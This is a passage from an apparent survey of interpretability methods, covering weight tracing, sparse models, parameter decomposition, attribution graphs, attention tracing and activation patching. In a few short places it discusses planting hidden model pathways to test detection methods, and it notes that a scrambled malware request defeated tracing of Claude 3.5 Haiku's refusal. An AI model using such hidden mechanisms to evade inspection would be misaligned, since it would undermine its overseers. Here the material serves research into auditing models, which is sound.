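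However, these scores depend on a collection of texts, and one of the main advantages of weight tracing is that it needs none. A connection that looks idle on one collection may matter on another, just as a neuron's label can change with the collection. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model fail. If so, filtering by ordinary text would hide the connections that an attacker could exploit. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

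Another weakness is that the more effectively a weight suppresses a feature, the more likely the scores are to miss it. In the last row of the table, the French feature may be keeping the feature for "the" inactive, yet both scores are zero because the two are never active together.

Turner, Wu and Batson found inhibition of this sort in a feature that activates on line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position has little net effect on the feature because its direct effect and its effect through attention nearly cancel. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The most important weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention to nearby code pushes the feature towards activating on these tokens as well as on line breaks, and the negative weights restrict it to line breaks.

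Their effectiveness score detects such effects by recalculating the target's activation without the weight. Suppose a feature activates when its input exceeds 1. Attention contributes 3 and a space contributes −4, so the total is −1. The feature is inactive, and ERA counts nothing. Without the weight from the space, the input would be 3 and the feature would activate, so the weight does have an effect. Apart from such cases, Turner, Wu and Batson found that effectiveness and a version of ERA gave quite similar results. They suggest further developing scores that take little compute, like ERA, for large models.

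### Training models with fewer weights

If a finished model has too many weights to sort, another option is to train one with very few nonzero weights. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

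A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many of them. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post on the same research, presents this restriction as a simple way to ensure that there are no interference weights. That holds if one treats neurons and single entries of the stream as the features. Gao and colleagues report that some of these units are still involved in several unrelated tasks, particularly in circuits for harder problems.

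They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit held at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) with similar overall prediction loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

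Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end in "]" or "]]". An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. An extra "[" in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close two brackets after a flat list. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and the full model also made the predicted mistake on long lists. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the predictions were tested on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

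The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models with the same abilities. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Below that size, making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

A sparse model is also a different model from the one people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on the ends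 of lines of code had a weaker effect.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiments on sparse two-layer models with 0.5 to 1.3 million non-zero weights, trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found several signs that searching for small circuits can produce a mechanism the full model does not use.

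One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more units, but 30 is still a small circuit for a behaviour that nobody would expect the model to have learned.

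Some units also play different roles in a circuit than in the full model. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit for "she" and "he". That circuit works only because the units this head copies from are nearly inactive on everything except names. Another unit distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

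The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". All the examples in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. The full model was right on 89 percent of these sentences and 81 percent of those with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original examples, but many of them were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

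Drori points out that these results count against the search method, not against sparse training. The criticism applies less to the bracket predictions by Gao and colleagues, since the long lists also misled the full model. Drori also set the removed units to zero rather than to their average activations, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though choosing between "she" and "he" would then have needed about 100 units.

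A researcher who works on parameter decomposition gave a likely explanation in a comment on Drori's post. Removing many units at once changes the output in many ways, and the search can select units whose removal causes errors that cancel out. The commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by restoring any of the removed units it chooses.

### Breaking the weights themselves into parts

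Parameter decomposition uses this kind of test to divide up an ordinary dense model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out the general aim: to find parts of the weights that add up to the original model, are as simple as possible, and are needed in only small numbers on any one input. The latest version is by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

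W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where each part reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that share dimensions.

A second network estimates each part's importance at each position in a text as a number g between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply each part by a number between g and 1 and require the output to stay nearly the same. A part with g = 1 must therefore stay fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anything between. During training, they choose some of the multipliers at random and others to damage the output as much as possible.

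This prevents the cancellation the commenter described. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might appear unimportant in a simple test. An opponent who removes only one of them changes the logit by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding and unembedding matrices. They allowed for up to 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each position. Doubling or quadrupling this limit did not increase the number used. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, a larger dictionary split features into narrower ones.

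The parts reproduce the model less well as the test becomes harder. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with every part on, 2.84 with random numbers for the unimportant parts, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with the unimportant parts off. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 percent of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against an adversarial search that took 20 steps to find a damaging combination, but it failed completely against one that took 160. The researchers argue that perfect resistance would not be desirable, but this does not settle how much resistance is enough.

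The weights for different features also may not always combine by simple addition. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features that are never active together. The network can store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number in the same dimension, then double both with a single weight of 2. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would wrongly give 4. The shared weight could be treated as a single part here, but in more complicated cases, where features share weights only partly, it is less clear what the parts should be.

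A post announcing the latest method describes it as more or less ready for models that people care about, but Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, warn that fully decomposing a large model would take vast amounts of computation. They propose decomposing only the weights that handle chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large part. From a transformer with four blocks, they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

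Decomposing the weights into parts does not remove interference. Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference in the virtual weights between these parts, because these connections also pass through the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish how strongly a part responds to an input from how important it is for the output, because superposition produces many responses with no important effect.

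Some researchers doubt that neurons are in superposition. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a narrower argument, since she still expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream. Part of her evidence is that parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers could study neurons directly, but the virtual weights between neurons in different layers would still contain interference.

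## Tracing the computation on a single prompt

A virtual weight contributes nothing on a text where its source feature is inactive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyzes one prompt at a time. Its attribution graphs show which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on that prompt. Weight tracing provides the connections, while activations determine which of them contribute and supply the features' labels.

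### Transcoders in place of the MLPs

Because MLPs make weights hard to follow, Ameisen and colleagues replaced them with transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and, when active, writes to others.

They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

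a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Models often strengthen the same piece of information in many successive layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all of these steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1.

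The largest transcoders were for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error is almost twice as large for Haiku, although its transcoder has three times as many features. The two transcoders also had different training data and sparsity penalties, so model size may not be the only reason.

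A replacement model is the original network with the transcoder in place of every MLP. The 18-layer model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors build up because each layer's input includes the errors of the layers before it.

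### The edges of the graph

To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention shares and the divisors used in layer normalisation, and hold these numbers fixed. They also add to each MLP output an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction.

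The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the value

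edge = a_s · w_st, where w_st = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s,ℓ is the direction s writes to at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction t reads from. The matrix J_ℓ sums all the paths from s's output at layer ℓ to t's input that go straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. Each head on a path multiplies the vector by its OV product and its fixed attention share.

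For example, suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 5. A later head gives "Digital" 0.4 of its attention, and the weights connecting the feature through this head to a "say D" feature multiply to 1.5. If there are no other paths, w_st is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the edge is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, so a researcher can see exactly how much each source contributed.

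Most interference is absent from the graph because edges connect only active features. A large virtual weight between a feature for French text and one for Java import statements won't appear on a prompt that contains only one of them. If both features are active, the interference should appear, and it does, because it changes the target feature's input on that prompt. The ERA score is roughly the average of such edges over many texts, excluding paths through attention.

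### Pruning

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the "say D" feature also receives −1 from another feature and 1 from an error term. "Digital" then has a 0.6 share of the input to "say D", and the other two have 0.2 each. If "say D" supplies half of the input to the output token, "Digital" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through this path. Because the calculation ignores signs, two features that contribute 5 and −5 would both count as influential even though their effects cancel.

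By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different settings on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG".

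| Influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph. Input from error terms and pruned nodes doesn't count toward it. A graph small enough to read in one sitting leaves out a substantial part of the computation.

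### How a model completes an acronym

In the main example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features activate others that promote that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Features that activate inside an acronym also contribute.

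Each of these labels stands for a set of features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped by hand. For instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for all their purposes.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group's activations in the original model. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicted. Reversing "say _A" hardly changed the output until they multiplied its activation by −5. They think such large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

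These tests are fairly lenient. The researchers kept attention fixed and, for each group, chose the range of layers where the intervention most affected the output. With attention fixed, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the intervention acts through the same weights used to calculate the edge. Indirect effects are more informative, such as whether a change to "Digital" reaches "DAG" through the features in between.

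"National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph does not explain.

### How well the graphs predict changes

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a graph could score well even if it got the sizes of the effects wrong.

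A stricter test makes the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, and compares the results layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the agreement got steadily worse in later layers. Errors in the size of the effect grew much more than errors in its direction, possibly because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed. Larger transcoders were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

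A long chain of features is therefore less trustworthy than a single step. Cross-layer transcoders reduce the problem by shortening the chains. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

Another common measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source training library, reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. However, a transcoder with a high score could still compute things differently from the model.

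The replacement score can also fall while a transcoder gets better at matching the model's predictions. In a joint replication by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's final predictions. This reduced the discrepancy in those predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

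### When attention makes the decision

Attribution graphs work poorly when the important step is determining where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph had strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model had copied the name but not why it had attended to it. Studies of induction heads in two-layer models had already explained this, so the graph explained less than an older method could.

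The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended had the same problem. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model chose B over the other options. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a circuit may cover only part of a mechanism, because the transcoders approximate only the MLPs.

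Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to deal with such cases. An attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, so they wrote both vectors as sums of feature directions. If the features at the attending position have activations a_i and directions v_i, and those at the attended position have b_j and u_j, the score is

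Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK u_j)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much a pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that they know which attention scores to examine.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads first carried to the token "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on where certain heads attended. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The researchers had to suppress the features for roughly 3 to 10 percent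 of all heads, probably because other heads compensated when only a few stopped attending to "Sally".

For the question about World War II, some heads attended to features marking a correct answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But the graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the earlier steps.

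When the researchers used the extended graphs to study how Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, they unexpectedly found no clear sign that it first worked out the fruit's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Some heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

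The extension also has limitations. Transcoder features many layers apart can be connected through too many chains of attention heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer, but this made the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also explains attention scores one position at a time, although the share of attention a head gives to one position depends on the scores of the others. Researchers still have to look by hand for why the head did not attend elsewhere.

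*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, in which GPT-2 is trained further to make its attention sparse. Accounting for 90 percent of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the original. As with weight-sparse models, these results describe the retrained network and may not apply to the original.

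Researchers can also study an attention head without building a graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov et al., 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into small, interpretable parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces a tool for viewing a head's behaviour over many texts, much as researchers already do for features.

### Features that are missing, inactive or too specific

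An error term contributes to other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Haiku refused a request to write malware that searches for passwords. The request had scrambled spelling and capitals, unlike most of the text used to train the transcoder. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what led to the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones of interest.

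A graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when a question is about someone familiar to the model. To explain why the model made up an answer about a person, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented Michael Batkin, but this method works only if the researcher already suspects what to vary.

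Other features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand makes a graph easier to read, but different features may belong in the group on the next prompt.

The labels can be wrong for the same reasons as any label inferred from the texts that activate a feature. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by running them on every pair of two-digit numbers. They had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but found that it represents a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Such an error would be much harder to detect in a feature related to refusals, because there is no complete list of possible inputs to test.

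### Steps that a transcoder skips

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter, but they may leave out steps that the model actually performs. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the model, the shorter graph is unfaithful to the model's computation.

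*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer has a single neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed the activations perfectly but never used a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

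The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because letting an already active early feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature later adds more. A reader of the post objected that the shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test, but pointed out that two models can give the same answers on every input and still compute them differently.

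The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, graphs from cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all of the top output to the first two layers, while graphs from per-layer transcoders attributed it roughly equally to every layer. This fits the idea that cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but nobody knows the correct circuits for these models, so the per-layer transcoders could be wrong too.

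### One run is not an algorithm

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call the graphs "execution traces", like the record of what a program did on one run. To find the general algorithm, a researcher has to compare runs on many prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku does addition. On "36+59=", one path estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit. Reversing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92. The researchers then took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense, and they showed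 a more general form of the structure in the single-prompt graph.

Even a collection of graphs may not show a pattern if the transcoder has split it up. Earlier research found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, but the graphs show separate features for combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a transcoder's training rewards it for preserving information rather than the geometry of the representation.

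### Circuits made of neurons

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B with the *CLT-Forge* library took 17 hours on eight of these chips. Once transcoders exist, drawing graphs takes less compute, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide a public tool, *circuit-tracer*, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Using the model's own neurons instead of transcoders requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error.

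Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders on all their measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Many had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which has no privileged basis, instead of the neurons' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance, which also holds attention and normalisation fixed, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

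They tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Let m be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

(m with only C intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

where ablation sets neurons to their average activations. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability. The connections were less sparse, since a circuit needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

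Arora and colleagues also repeated an Anthropic study of a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons had high importance scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. No single neuron in GPT-2 XL had shown such an effect.

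These results support the two-step explanation, but the 23 neurons were selected from a much larger circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Many transcoder features are copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' neurons. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features accounted for 57.9 percent of all feature activations in the 1B model and 82.8 percent in the 27B model. They were rare in early layers. The transcoders had the same width for every model size, so those for larger models had fewer features per neuron, which may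 explain much of the increase.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. In one dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94 percent of the neuron features reappeared after retraining from a different random start, compared with about 9 percent of the other features. In a dictionary of a million, the figures were 91 percent and about 1 percent. A graph built mainly from the other features could therefore look quite different if someone retrained the transcoder. The other features also matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input less well than the neuron features did.

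Neurons do better than transcoders on some measures and worse on others. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B with only their most active neurons, plus a small trained correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker ones were more mixed. Transcoders were much better at finding specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the intended phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never was.

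## Checking explanations by changing the network

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a component by changing the component and seeing whether the output changes, as in the intervention tests of neuron descriptions. Such a test gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because any change in the output must result from the intervention. But the altered network may also do things that the intact network never does.

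### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, with its average output over many texts (mean ablation), or with its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). If the model then gets worse at a task, the head probably helped the model do that task.

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from another, chosen text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores one component's activation on this text, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. The component can be a whole layer, a head, a neuron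 or a direction (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

A researcher can patch in either direction, by restoring one component's normal activation while the model runs on a corrupted text, or by corrupting one component while the model runs on the normal text. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose two heads can supply the word "Paris", and the output is 1 if the model says "Paris" and 0 if it doesn't.

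| | Effect of restoring one head | Effect of corrupting one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Both heads are needed | 0 | 1 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the second effect minus the first an interaction effect. This difference is −1 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. The paper proves that it is zero when the later layers respond linearly, and tends to be small when the activations barely differ between the two texts.

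Their experiments fit this. They ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by both kinds of patching. For subject-verb agreement, where the two texts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996. For the recipient-naming task, with sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted text swapped the names and 0.509 when it differed more from the original. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 for the texts that differed more.

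The effects of ablating single heads also don't sum to the effect of ablating them together. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task did.

### Directions that work only when patched

Many researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component, since a component may represent several things. If v is a direction of length one, patching from text A into text B changes B's activation vector h_B to

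h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues show that changing a layer's activation can change the answer through a path that the model never uses. Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) on one kind of text and (−1, 0) on another. The model's correct answers are 1 and −1, but they reach the output by a different route, because later layers ignore this layer's first coordinate. Later layers would add twice the second coordinate to the answer, but it is always zero in the unchanged network.

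Now patch from the second text into the first along v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot products with v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 times v:

(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, exactly as if the researcher had found the direction that carries the answer.

| Patched part | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 1 |
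| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Whole layer | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The first coordinate differs between the texts but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant. The diagonal direction combines them, so a difference in the first coordinate produces a change in the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the recipient task, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to copy the other name. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. They applied it to the MLP neurons in layer 8, which previous work had not found to be part of the circuit, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each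 patch removed. At 0 percent the patch has no effect, and above 100 percent the model tends to give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

| Location | DAS direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching all the neurons slightly helps the model. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The researchers also confirmed that the heads known to send the signal write to this direction.

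This illusion can easily arise in an MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, which write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. The residual stream is safer because everything earlier layers pass on at that token has to go through it.

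Other researchers have disputed how often the illusion occurs in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested detection methods by planting hidden paths in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The paths were inactive on all the test texts but could become active under an intervention. Switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. In models whose planted paths pushed single neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on a task with "he" and "she" came mostly from those paths.

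Two common distance measures, which check whether the patched activation looks unusual, did worse than guessing at detecting such cases on the pronoun task, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen did better by limiting every later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden path pushed neurons outside those ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

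In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one setting, where Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The illusion may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but these figures don't count interventions that relied on abnormal combinations of normal values.

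### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the leading token's logit, with its total effect, which is the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, which is surprising because ablation might also disrupt later layers and lower the logit further.

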